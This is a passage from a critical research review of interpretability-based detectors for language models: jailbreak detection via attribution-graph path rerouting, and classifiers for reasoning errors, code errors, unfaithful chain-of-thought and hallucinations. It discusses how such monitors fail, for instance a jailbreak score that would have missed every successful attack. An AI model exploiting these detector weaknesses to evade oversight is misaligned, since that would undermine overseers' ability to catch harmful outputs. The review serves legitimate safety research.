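The team tried to restore refusals in the four successful attacks by setting to zero the three features that had increased most under each attack. None of the four interventions worked. The paper suggests that the attacks spread their effects over many features, but it could also be that the chosen features did not matter to the output. The interventions also did not test the central claim, since none of them restored the paths that the attack was supposed to have rerouted.

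The attack experiments use one model, and a second appears only in a comparison of transcoder quality. The abstract, however, describes experiments on several open models and says that interventions made the model more robust.

There are two reasons to doubt that these graphs could capture the relevant computation. The main analysis covers only the first six of the model's 32 layers, while *JailbreakScope* found the same model's most important refusal and compliance heads in layers 21 and 26. The edges also connect features only at the same token position, so they can't show attention moving information between words, the step where the Haiku attack seems to have succeeded.

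When Wagle and colleagues extended the graphs to the first 16 layers, using the same 30 pairs, the correlation fell to 0.213 and was no longer significant (p = 0.258). The new scores were practically unrelated to the original ones, with a correlation of −0.059. They blame poor transcoders in the added layers and maintain that the result from the early layers stands.

But two early layers, 3 and 5 (counting from zero), have the same problem. Their transcoders explain only 21% and 44% of the variation in the MLP's output, although the text reports more than 98% for every layer. The paper also reports that its graphs closely reproduce the model's predictions, but they do so only because they include error nodes. Without those nodes, the predictions were completely different.

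### The test on 500 more pairs

The larger sample did not settle whether path rerouting predicts an attack's success. The researchers ran the same analysis on 500 further pairs, this time with benign and attack prompts on unrelated topics, and 42 of the attacks succeeded. Path rerouting was exactly zero for every pair, so it could not separate successful attacks from failed ones, and its AUROC was 50%.

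The paper explains that the graphs in these pairs shared almost no matched nodes and therefore had no paths to compare. But by its formula, a path missing from the attack graph has a strength of zero there, so its rerouting should be almost exactly 1. The software must have skipped such paths and returned zero when none were left. It therefore gave its lowest score to the pairs whose graphs differed most, and any alarm based on a high score would have missed all 42 successful attacks.

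Wagle and colleagues treat this as a limit on where the measurement applies, not as evidence against the mechanism. That is fair, since an undefined measurement can't refute the mechanism. But the limit is severe for a detector, because a user's prompt doesn't come with a benign prompt to compare it with. Someone would have to write a suitable one for each prompt, on a closely related topic, before the score meant anything. The researchers leave alternatives, such as comparing an attack with a range of benign prompts, to future work.

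It also has no probe as a baseline, so even a reliable correlation would not have shown that graphs detect successful attacks better than activations do. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025) provides a suitable baseline, with probes trained to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the hidden states of the prompt alone. An earlier version of the paper reports 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods, compared with the 30 pairs behind the rerouting result.

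These probes were accurate on attacks like those in their training data, but their transfer to other attacks varied by attack family. Shifting the hidden states along directions from the probes made the model more or less likely to comply, as predicted, and non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones. The uneven transfer leaves room for a better detector. To show that graphs provide one, researchers would have to train probes and graph-based detectors on some families of attack and test both on others.

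## Detecting reasoning errors from attribution graphs

Zhao and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Edinburgh, compared attribution graphs with probes for detecting reasoning errors, a comparison Wagle and colleagues didn't make for jailbreaks. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), uses a classifier trained on attribution graphs to find wrong steps in a model's written-out reasoning. It beat every baseline on three datasets. On arithmetic, its AUROC was 92.47%, compared with 54.22% for a linear probe on the hidden state. But the probes were weak, and the graph classifier also used information that doesn't depend on the graph's edges, so tracing may explain only part of the improvement.

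### From a reasoning step to a score

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked through three kinds of problem in written steps, and CRV scored each step separately. The Boolean problems were expressions such as "(True or False) and True". The arithmetic problems combined single-digit numbers by addition, subtraction and multiplication. The third kind came from GSM8K, a public set of school-level word problems.

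The researchers first trained a transcoder for the MLP in each of the model's 32 layers. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 most active on each token. They trained the transcoders on 10 billion tokens of general text. Further training on chat conversations made no consistent difference to the results.

They then built and pruned one graph at the last token of each step, with at most 4,096 feature nodes and 10 candidate output tokens.

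An attribution graph explains the next token, so the graph for a step that ends in "7 × 14 = 98" explains what the model writes after 98 but does not directly explain why it chose to multiply. The graph can still contain evidence of a mistake in the step, because features on the step's tokens influence the next token.

Zhao and colleagues also took the graph one step earlier, before the model began writing the step being checked. The AUROC fell from 92.47% to 85.95% on arithmetic and from 75.87% to 68.66% on Boolean problems, but barely changed on GSM8K (70.17% and 70.32%). A graph from before the step can't contain traces of a mistake made during it, so much of CRV's signal must come from recognising situations where the model is likely to go wrong. On GSM8K, all of the signal could come from this.

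CRV next reduces each graph to a fixed list of statistics in three families:

| Family | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Global | Number of active features before pruning, number of nodes left after pruning, probability of the most likely next token, entropy of the prediction |
| Node | Average, maximum and spread of feature activations, influence of features and error nodes, number of remaining features in each layer |
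| Topological | Number and weights of edges, density, centrality, connected components, path lengths |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Density is the share of possible edges that are present, so a graph with 5 nodes and 6 of the 20 possible directed edges has a density of 0.3. Centrality is high for nodes that have many edges or lie on many paths. One of the path-length measures is the length of the shortest route from any input token to any output token, which the researchers expected to be long when the model ignores its instructions.

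None of these statistics records what a feature represents. CRV can detect that a few features dominate a graph, but not whether they concern multiplication or something irrelevant. The paper lists this as a limitation and suggests that future work build classifiers that use the features' meanings.

Finally, a gradient-boosting classifier turns the statistics into a score. It consists of many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree might first check whether the graph has more than 2,000 nodes, then whether its density is below 0.25.

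### Labels for the steps

Another model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judged whether each step was correct, given the problem, the right answer and the earlier steps. For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, the team added an automatic check. They asked the original model to write out the simplified expression after each step, and a program tested whether the expression's value had changed. For example, after "3 + 5 = 8", (3 + 5) × 2 should become 8 × 2, and both equal 16. The team kept a step only when the two checks gave the same result.

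This rule seems to have discarded most of the errors. The model's reported accuracy at each difficulty level implies about 3,900 wrong answers to the 30,000 Boolean expressions with five or more operators. Each wrong answer should involve at least one wrong step, yet the dataset has only about 250 wrong steps. For arithmetic, the same calculation gives about 9,250 wrong answers, but the dataset has fewer than 1,900 wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous errors were more likely to be discarded. CRV's test therefore covers mainly clear errors and makes errors look rarer than they are in the model's work.

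Four of the researchers also labelled about 700 steps from the Boolean and arithmetic problems by hand. They agreed with the judge on 84.1% of them, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.26. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Most steps are correct, so two raters who usually answer "correct" will often agree by chance. The reported figures imply a chance agreement of about 78.5%, so the observed agreement of 84.1% gives a kappa of (0.841 − 0.785) / (1 − 0.785) = 0.26. The humans agreed with one another on 87.3% of steps, for a kappa of 0.42.

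Most of the disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier mistake. If a model has already written a wrong number, a later sum can be correct for that number but useless for solving the problem. The team therefore deleted everything after the first wrong step in each solution. This should make the final labels for the Boolean and arithmetic steps better than a kappa of 0.26 suggests, especially as those labels also had to agree with the program.

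The GSM8K labels depend on the judge alone, and some are probably false. The dataset contains about 577 steps labeled wrong, with at most one per solution. The model answered 75.82% of the questions correctly, which leaves about 319 wrong answers among the 1,319 questions in the official test set. If the team used one solution per question, at least 258 of the steps labeled wrong, or 45%, come from solutions that reached the right answer. The model may have recovered from a real mistake in some of these solutions, but probably not in all of them. False labels would tend to lower every detector's score, which may partly explain why CRV did worst on GSM8K.

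### Scores against the baselines

The table gives AUROC as a percentage. The MLP probe is a small neural network, and its scores come from Zhao and colleagues' ICLR 2026 poster.

| Dataset | CRV | Best baseline | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 58.81 (probability of the top token) | 52.91 | 53.63 |
| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 76.45 (energy) | 54.22 | 54.41 |
| GSM8K | 70.17 | 62.55 (energy) | 55.86 | 56.02 |

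Energy combines the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens into a single number. Neither energy nor the probability of the top token requires training or access to the hidden states, and both beat the probes by a clear margin. Among methods that follow how the hidden state changes from layer to layer, the best scored 69.39% on arithmetic.

CRV still outperformed the other methods on arithmetic among expressions with the same number of operators, whether five, seven or ten. This rules out the explanation that the classifier only learned to tell long expressions from short ones.

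The Boolean scores are imprecise because the test set, 20% of the data, contained only about 50 wrong steps. By a standard approximation, that puts a margin of about 8 points either way on CRV's AUROC. A lead of 17 points is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the Boolean score depended on the classifier. It dropped to 61.71% when a random forest, another method that combines decision trees, replaced gradient boosting, and it was 76.4% with logistic regression. The choice mattered much less on arithmetic, where all three classifiers scored between 89.5% and 92.99%.

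The scores may also be somewhat high. The paper splits the Boolean and arithmetic data at random and doesn't specify whether all the steps from one problem stayed on the same side of the split. Overlap of this kind slightly raised ACT-ViT's scores.

### False alarms

Even the arithmetic score would translate into a lot of false alarms for someone who wanted to catch nearly every error. CRV's FPR@95 on Boolean problems is 79.17%, and 0.2% of the steps are wrong. Out of 100,000 steps, 200 would be wrong and CRV would catch 190 of them. It would also flag 79.17% of the 99,800 correct steps, which is about 79,000. Here is the same calculation for all three datasets, using each one's share of wrong steps:

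| Dataset | Wrong steps in 100,000 | Errors caught | FPR@95 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 200 | 190 | 79.17% | 79,000 | 0.2% |
| Arithmetic | 1,200 | 1,140 | 37.09% | 36,600 | 3.0% |
| GSM8K | 6,600 | 6,270 | 79.61% | 74,400 | 7.8% |

Flagging 95% of the Boolean steps at random would also catch about 190 errors, with about 94,800 false alarms. On GSM8K, 6.6% of randomly flagged steps would be wrong, compared with 7.8% of the steps CRV flags, so CRV is barely better than random flagging at this threshold.

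The discarded errors make the Boolean figure look worse than it should. If the 3,900 or so wrong answers each contributed one wrong step, the true share of wrong steps would be about 3%. In 100,000 steps, CRV would then catch 2,850 errors and raise 76,800 false alarms, provided it caught the discarded errors at the same rate as those in the dataset. About 3.6% of its alarms would be real, which is still too few to make checking them by hand practical.

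Catching 95% of errors is a demanding target, though. On arithmetic, CRV's AUPR is 28.92%, compared with 5.59% for the best baseline and 1.2% for random scores, and the random forest reached 43.68%. A stricter threshold would therefore be much more precise there, with real errors making up a fairly high share of the flagged steps. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a developer debugging their own model, who may only need a good supply of failures to study. The Boolean AUPR of 0.97% is too low even for that.

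### Why the probes did so badly

The linear probe read the average hidden state over all the tokens in a step. The team chose the probe's layer on a small validation set, and for both Boolean problems and GSM8K the best was layer 0, the token embeddings, before the model has processed the text. At this layer, each token has the same vector wherever it appears, so the average reflects only which tokens the step contains and in what proportions. "8 − 5 = 3" and "5 − 8 = 3" have the same average, although only the first is correct. The average also contains no information about the problem or the earlier steps.

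Strangely, layer 0 came out best. Averages from later layers may have been no more useful, but a small validation set would have contained very few Boolean errors, so the choice of layer could easily have been due to noise. For arithmetic, the team chose layer 9 of 32, and the probe still scored only 54.22%.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) detected similar errors from hidden states by choosing the token more carefully. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, they read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes its result. They tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on three-digit addition problems. One of their detectors uses one probe to predict the first digit the model is about to write and another to predict the first digit of the correct sum, and flags an error when the two differ. On data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, most of their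 detectors were more than 90% accurate in the later layers.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the probe for the correct sum was simply doing the addition itself. Probes could decode the two numbers being added almost perfectly at layer 5, but probes for the sum became accurate only in much later layers. If the probe were doing the addition, it should have worked as soon as the numbers were available.

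The same approach worked on GSM8K word problems that need only addition, with each step written as an equation in a fixed format. Detectors trained on these steps were 80% to 90% accurate, and detectors trained only on the plain sums still exceeded 80%. This task is narrower than CRV's, and its data is more balanced. A detector that compares digits would also miss some of the errors that CRV is meant to catch. For example, multiplying 7 by 14 to get 98 is correct arithmetic, but it is the wrong step if an addition in the expression should be done first.

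*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) covers a wider range of mathematics. A small neural network applied to the hidden states detected wrong solutions with an AUROC of 94.4%, and linear probes did at least as well. In one example, the model calculated weekly milk production by multiplying the daily amount by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, but the probe gave the solution an error score of 0.932. On commonsense questions, the probes' AUROC was only 63% to 69%, and probes trained on mathematics did even worse. These probes classify whole solutions, which may be easier than classifying individual steps, because a probe can predict some errors by recognising hard questions.

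*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also provides some evidence from the model family that Zhao and colleagues used. It took single hidden states from the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to predict whether copying a state into a run without written reasoning would produce the right answer. The probes reached an AUROC of 88% on multistep arithmetic problems, which the model almost never solved without written reasoning. The probes weren't trained to predict whether a reasoning step was correct, but the result suggests that individual hidden states in this model contain information about multistep arithmetic in a form that a linear probe can use.

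CRV's advantage over the probes probably overstates its advantage over activations in general. None of these stronger probes was run on CRV's data, so how much of the advantage would remain is unknown. The choice of token can't fully explain the advantage either. Zhao and colleagues' probe on the last token did slightly worse than the average, even though CRV takes its graph at that same token. But the graph also includes features from earlier tokens, while the probe used a single hidden state.

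### What the edges contribute

The difference in classifiers doesn't explain the gap, because logistic regression on arithmetic had an AUROC of 89.5% with the graph statistics and 54.22% with the average hidden state. However, the graph statistics mix several kinds of information. Neither the paper nor its appendix includes a classifier trained on transcoder activations without edges, so it is unclear how much the edges added.

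The closest available test is an ablation in which the team removed one family of statistics at a time and retrained the classifier on the arithmetic data:

| Statistics removed | AUROC | AUPR | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.47 | 28.92 | 37.09 |
| Global | 89.62 | 24.35 | 44.54 |
| Node | 88.31 | 23.25 | 49.07 |
| Topological | 90.89 | 26.83 | 39.19 |

Removing the topological statistics, which describe the pattern of edges most directly, reduced detection performance the least. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the state of important individual features matters more here than the overall structure of the graph. That is hard to reconcile with their main claim that errors leave structural fingerprints, and it makes a detector based on activations look more promising.

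However, a classifier without the topological statistics still depends on edges, because node influence and pruning are both calculated from them. For example, every transcoder keeps 128 features per token, so the feature counts would be almost the same in every layer before pruning. Any information these counts give about errors must therefore come from the pruning, and so from the edges.

The node family also includes plain activation levels, and the global family includes the model's confidence in its next token. Confidence probably isn't the main source of the arithmetic result, since the probability of the top token alone scored only 61.87% and entropy alone 60.03%, but it could still help in combination with other statistics. The families also overlap, so removing one may barely change the score because the others contain the same information. Only running the same classifier with and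 without edges would show how much the edges contribute.

Text length may explain part of the GSM8K result. The poster from Zhao and colleagues reports how far five statistics differ between correct and incorrect GSM8K steps, using Cohen's d (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation). The last column estimates the AUROC of each statistic alone from its d, assuming both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

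| Statistic | Cohen's d | Approximate AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Total active features | 0.855 | 73% |
| Nodes left after pruning | 0.719 | 69% |
| Average node influence | 0.662 | 68% |
| Graph density | 0.600 | 66% |
| Average edge weight | 0.529 | 65% |

The statistic with the largest difference is the number of active features before pruning, which doesn't use edges and hardly depends on activations. With 128 active features in each of 32 layers, every token adds about 4,096, so the total is nearly proportional to the number of tokens in the text so far. The values on the poster run from about 0.5 to 2 million, which corresponds to roughly 120 to 490 tokens.

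By this estimate, counting tokens would separate right from wrong GSM8K steps about as well as the full classifier, which scored 70.17%. The estimate is rough because the real distributions may not be bell-shaped. But long problems and late steps could easily contain more mistakes, which would also explain why CRV did no worse on GSM8K when it used a graph from before the step. None of the baselines measured length, and averaging over a step's tokens removes most information about it. Length is a less likely explanation on arithmetic, where there are separate results for each number of operators, although steps within those groups still come at different points in a solution.

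Zhao and colleagues also compressed all the statistics for the GSM8K steps into two dimensions and plotted them. Incorrect steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones. The team calls the area with only correct steps a "zone of computational integrity" and suggests that many errors closely resemble valid steps. If so, CRV might be more useful for clearing some steps as safe than for picking out wrong ones. At the threshold that catches 95% of errors, it clears about 20% of the correct GSM8K steps. But the dataset has 14 correct steps for every incorrect one, so the correct steps would cover a wider area of the plot even if both groups had the same distribution.

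### Transfer between tasks

CRV did poorly on tasks it was not trained on. The last row of this table of AUROCs gives the best baseline for each task. These baselines need no training data.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
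| Best baseline | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

Classifiers tested on a different task from the one they were trained on beat the baseline only when trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean problems, and then by only 2.77 points. The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04% on GSM8K, which also involves a lot of arithmetic. Classifiers trained on Boolean problems and tested on GSM8K, or the reverse, scored below chance.

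A classifier trained on all three datasets restored nearly all of the arithmetic score and slightly outperformed the specialist classifier on GSM8K. On Boolean problems it reached 65.18%, which closed only about a quarter of the gap between the best transferred classifier (61.58%) and the specialist (75.87%). One detector can therefore cover several known tasks, but these results give no evidence about new tasks because the classifier was trained on examples from every task it was tested on.

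The paper's explanation is that errors in different tasks come from different patterns of computation. A simpler possibility is that decision trees compare each statistic with a fixed cut-off, while the statistics change with the task. For example, a classifier trained on long word problems might learn that more than a million active features is a sign of error, but that cut-off would mean little for short Boolean expressions. Rescaling the statistics separately for each task, or using a detector based on the meanings of features, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

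The probes were so close to chance on their own tasks that this study can't show whether graphs transfer better or worse than activations. Sun and colleagues got activation probes to transfer from sums to word problems, but both tasks required addition, and the probes read the same token in each.

### Two corrected mistakes

The strongest claim in Zhao and colleagues' abstract is that the error signatures are "not merely correlational". They base it on two interventions. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7, and got 105 instead of 147. CRV flagged the multiplication step. The statistics that mattered most to the classifier pointed to an unusually high activation late in the model, which the researchers traced to a single last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set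 that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 to 14 first and got the right answer.

In the second case the expression was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model reached 41 and then subtracted it from −1, giving −42. CRV flagged this step too. The researchers suspected that the model had failed to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1, so they amplified a multiplication feature just before the step. The model then multiplied −1 by 41 and answered −41.

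These interventions show that the features can change which operation the model chooses. However, the first intervention, which set a last-layer feature to zero, may have done little more than make the word "Multiply" less likely. A feature in the last layer can affect only the next token, because there is no later layer to use it. The team didn't compare this intervention with lowering the word's probability directly.

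The two cases also needed opposite changes, one weakening multiplication and the other strengthening it. CRV's score indicates only that a step looks wrong, so a person had to work out which operation was missing or misplaced. A threshold on the multiplication feature wouldn't solve this, because the corrected solution to the first problem also contains a multiplication one step later, where the feature would presumably be active too.

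Both interventions changed activations, and neither tested the effect of changing a graph's edges or shape alone. They are evidence that particular features can cause errors, but they don't show that the statistics CRV relies on, such as density or the number of nodes, reflect the causes. The paper doesn't report how many other interventions the team tried, or any results from changing random features or applying the same change to correct steps. Zhao and colleagues call the first case a proof of concept, not a general solution. To support the broader claim, they would need to choose features by a fixed rule, apply it to a large set of flagged steps, and count how many mistakes it corrects and how many correct steps it breaks.

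## Graph-based detection of code errors and hallucinations

CodeCircuit applies the graph classifier for reasoning errors to computer programs, while CHARM uses a graph built from attention, which takes less compute to build, to detect hallucinations. Both outperformed most of the detectors in their tests. Only CHARM's tests included trained activation probes, and its best version beat them by 1 to 4 AUROC points.

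### Finding wrong lines of code

In CodeCircuit, He and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 2B solve short problems from MBPP, a public set of basic Python tasks, and the same tasks translated into Java and C++. They built an attribution graph for each line of code and reduced it to the same three families of statistics that Zhao and colleagues used. A gradient-boosting classifier then used these statistics to predict whether the line was wrong. CodeCircuit is not a fully independent replication, because Zheng Zhao, the first author of the reasoning study, is also one of its joint first authors.

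The AUROCs, as percentages, look impressive:

| Method | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top token | 51.25 | 56.29 | 54.06 |
| Perplexity | 51.24 | 56.29 | 54.06 |
| Entropy | 51.42 | 56.56 | 53.16 |
| Temperature scaling | 50.86 | 55.65 | 55.79 |
| Energy | 49.45 | 57.52 | 42.78 |
| Chain-of-Embedding, real version | 50.75 | 49.68 | 59.07 |
| Chain-of-Embedding, complex version | 51.10 | 52.46 | 56.40 |
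| CoT-Kinetics | 51.41 | 56.57 | 53.16 |
| CodeCircuit | 79.89 | 68.06 | 72.21 |

None of the eight baselines is trained on labelled errors, and none is an activation probe. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of using graphs from the benefit of training a classifier.

CodeCircuit would also raise many false alarms at a threshold that catches 95% of errors. In 1,000 lines of Python with the dataset's error rate of 18.4%, it would flag about 175 of the 184 wrong lines and about 635 correct ones, so only 22% of the flagged lines would be wrong.

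The labels came from GPT-4o, and the team did not run the code to check them. The team told GPT-4o to mark as wrong the first line that violated the task and every line after it, so a correct return statement at the end of a faulty function counts as an error. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting everything after the first wrong step.

The rule makes a line's position predictive of whether it counts as wrong. If every program had ten lines, a third of the programs contained a mistake, and the first mistake were equally likely to fall on any line, about 18% of lines would count as wrong, as in the Python data. A detector that used only line position would then have an AUROC of about 68%, or 83% if every program contained a mistake. CodeCircuit can probably detect position, because one of its inputs is the total number of active features, which grows with the text. That total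 differs between correct and incorrect lines by about half a standard deviation, enough for an AUROC of roughly 64% on its own.

A line's position may also help explain why CodeCircuit seems to improve on harder code. Its AUROC on Python rose from about 80% for 10-line programs to nearly 92% for 30-line programs. He and colleagues attribute the gain to the richer internal activity in longer programs, but longer programs are also more likely to contain a mistake, which makes the line number more informative. It is also unclear how the longest programs fit the team's settings, which skip prompts longer than 550 characters. If that limit includes the code written so far, few 30-line programs would qualify.

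### Transfer between programming languages

Training on one language and testing on another removed much of the advantage:

| Trained on | Tested on Python | Tested on Java | Tested on C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.89 | 62.15 | 57.10 |
| Java | 55.42 | 68.06 | 59.33 |
| C++ | 53.18 | 58.74 | 72.21 |
| Best baseline | 51.42 | 57.52 | 59.07 |

He and colleagues call this robust generalisation because every transferred classifier beat the baseline that uses the top token's probability. Five of the six also beat the best baseline for each language, but by at most 4.6 points. The test is also fairly easy, since the model, the labelling rule and the underlying problems stay the same.

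The paper also plots the graph statistics in two dimensions, where correct lines often form a dense group inside a wider spread of incorrect ones. It describes this as consistent with the reasoning study, but in that study the incorrect steps formed the dense group, so the two plots don't support a common signature of error.

### The influence of error nodes

One of the graph properties in the CodeCircuit paper is the error-to-feature influence ratio:

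η = (sum of |w| over edges leaving error nodes) / (sum of |w| over edges leaving feature nodes)

where w is the weight of an edge. If the edges leaving error nodes have weights of 2 and −1, and those leaving features have weights of 4, −1 and 1, the ratio is 3/6, or 0.5. He and colleagues interpret a high ratio as a sign that the model is using opaque heuristics, which would make a mistake more likely.

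But these errors are the transcoder's, and the model may be working normally. A high ratio could mean only that the line is unlike the transcoder's training text, and unusual code can be correct. The size of the transcoder's error can also be measured without any edges, so it would make a natural baseline. The classifier inputs listed in the paper include the total and average influence of the error nodes but not the ratio. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, the team did not remove one family of statistics at a time, so the contribution of the error nodes is unknown.

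### Repairing code

He and colleagues describe one repair in detail. The model was writing a binary search, which finds a number's place in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. It wrote `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`, which can make the loop run forever. The team traced the mistake to a middle-layer feature that they interpret as "greedy matching". When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote the correct line. They also mention repairs made by amplifying other features, but they don't report how many attempts failed or how the same changes affect correct code.

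Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, counted both the programs their intervention repaired and the ones it broke. They used the base version of Gemma 2 2B on MBPP and labelled programs by running the tests. Adding an SAE feature associated with correct code repaired 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Unlike CodeCircuit, which picked a feature for a particular mistake, they applied one feature everywhere. Still, CodeCircuit's single successful repair is not enough to estimate its success rate.

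### Activation detectors for code

Tahimic and Cheng also tested single SAE features as detectors, reading them just before the model began to write. The AUROC was only about 60%. They still call error detection reliable because one feature had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.821. Their precision and recall figures imply that roughly two-thirds of the programs were wrong, so flagging every program would have given an F1 of about 0.8.

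This is well below CodeCircuit's 79.89% on Python, but the feature was used to predict from the prompt whether a whole program would be correct, while CodeCircuit evaluated lines the model had already written. A probe trained on the hidden states of each line would be a closer comparison to CodeCircuit.

Such probes would have been easy to find. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025) derived a direction by contrasting the hidden states of correct and incorrect programs for the same task. In four models, this direction ranked programs better than the model's own likelihoods or stated confidence. They write that earlier work on activations had not been linked directly to code correctness. But one of the papers they cite there is by Bui and colleagues, who found that internal representations correlate strongly with whether a program passes its tests,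 according to *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026).

### Comparing circuits with written reasoning

The missing baseline is also a problem for CIE-Scorer, the method in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, which is meant to detect written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. A graph neural network turns the attribution graph for each sentence into a list of numbers, and the average hidden state of the sentence gives a second list. CIE-Scorer then builds two graphs that link the sentences, one from each kind of list, and measures the distance between them. It treats a large distance as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

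On TruthfulQA, CIE-Scorer was 78% accurate, compared with 68% for Zhao and colleagues' classifier and 61.1% for a language-model judge. Zhao and colleagues' classifier ran out of memory on two of the four datasets. CIE-Scorer's scores for the mathematics and biology datasets need checking because they appear to be swapped between the main results and the ablation.

Removing the network that processes the attribution graphs lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points. This removes a trained component as well as the edges, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. The method already computes average hidden states from layer 15, and a probe on those alone would have been an easy comparison to add. A detector trained on biology questions had a slightly higher F1 on logic questions than one trained on logic, but most detectors transferred to or from mathematics kept less than half of their original score.

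Studies of models that read images provide weaker evidence. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the graphs of 100 hallucinated answers differ on average from those of 50 correct answers in properties such as path length. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds graphs from correlations between neurons and outperforms classifiers that use only the text. The paper presents this result as evidence that the graphs are informative and does not present the method as a competitive detector.

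### CHARM's attention graph

CHARM, by Frasca and colleagues, builds a graph of the tokens in the prompt and the answer without needing transcoders. It links a token to an earlier one if any attention head gives the earlier token a weight above 0.05, but omits links between prompt tokens. Each link stores the attention weights from every head and layer, with those at or below 0.05 set to zero. Each node stores the token's attention to itself and, optionally, its hidden state at a chosen layer.

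A graph neural network then updates every token using its links:

h′ᵢ = up(hᵢ, average over linked tokens j of msg(hⱼ, aᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ))

Here hᵢ is the current list of numbers for token i, aᵢⱼ holds the attention weights on the link, and pᵢⱼ records whether token j belongs to the prompt or the answer. The functions "msg" and "up" are small trained networks. One round gives a token information about the tokens it attends to, and a second round adds information about the tokens that those attend to. CHARM can score each token separately or average the tokens to score the whole answer.

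Unlike the edges of an attribution graph, CHARM's links don't measure influence, since a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the answer. CHARM's graph also has no nodes for the features computed by the MLPs. Frasca and colleagues don't claim that the graph is causal. In *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, they say they want to correlate internal states with failures without first reverse-engineering the model.

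CHARM can still show where an answer goes wrong. In one example, the model said Barry Pepper played Sheriff Ed Tom Bell in *True Grit*, and CHARM flagged the sheriff's name, which belongs to a character in *No Country for Old Men*.

### CHARM against activation probes

Frasca and colleagues tested individual tokens in answers based on a document (NQ) and in news summaries (CNN), both written by Llama-2-7B-chat. They also scored whole answers by Mistral-7B to questions about films (Movies), sentences that invite gender stereotypes (WinoBias) and arithmetic problems (Math). The activation probes were logistic regressions on layer 24, 28 or 32. These are the AUROCs, as percentages:

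| Dataset | Best activation probe | CHARM, attention only | CHARM, attention and layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 73.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 |
| CNN | 71.3 | 75.4 | 70.9 |
| Movies | 77.0 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| WinoBias | 76.6 | 70.4 | 77.8 |
| Math | 78.1 | 76.5 | 80.8 |

The paper says that CHARM consistently outperforms other methods, but neither version of CHARM beats the best probe on all five datasets. The attention-only version loses to the best probe on WinoBias and Math, and the combined version loses to it on NQ and CNN. Users would have to use validation data to choose a version for each task.

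This pattern makes sense because the prompts in NQ and CNN contain the correct facts, so attention to the prompt should help show whether the model used them. Answers in the other datasets depend more on what the model knows or calculates, which the hidden state is more likely to reveal. Frasca and colleagues suggest that activations led the combined version to learn accidental patterns on NQ and CNN. The tests did not include ACT-ViT, which reads activations from every layer, so CHARM's lead over the best available activation detector may be smaller than measured.

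CHARM transferred between datasets only slightly better than a probe. When trained on NQ and tested on CNN, CHARM scored 64.1%, compared with 63.4% for the layer-24 probe. In the other direction, the scores were 65.5% and 63.8%. Lookback Lens, a simpler detector based on the share of attention that goes to the prompt, was best on the first transfer at 68.6% and worst on the second at 62.0%. CHARM handled longer texts better than a change of dataset, scoring 74.5% on sequences of up to about 2,700 tokens after training on sequences of up to about 1,200.

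### What the links contribute

To isolate the graph, Frasca and colleagues removed all the links and trained a network on the nodes alone. They tuned this version separately, with and without activations, and kept the best results:

| Dataset | Best activation probe | Nodes without links | Full CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 71.3 | 70.8 | 75.4 |
| Math | 78.1 | 80.6 | 81.7 |

On CNN, the links account for the whole improvement over the probe. On Math, most of the improvement remains without the links and probably comes from a more flexible classifier that reads every token. Full CHARM used hidden states from layer 32 on Math here. Adding those from layers 24 and 28 raised its score to 82.7%, about as large a gain as the links gave.

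Removing the links also removes the attention weights they carry, so the CNN result could come from those weights rather than the pattern of connections. Lookback Lens's results support this explanation. It doesn't pass information along a graph, yet with tuning it scored 74.4% on CNN, an improvement over the probe three-quarters as large as CHARM's. On NQ it scored 71.9%, slightly below the best probe, so CHARM's graph network does seem to detect something extra there.

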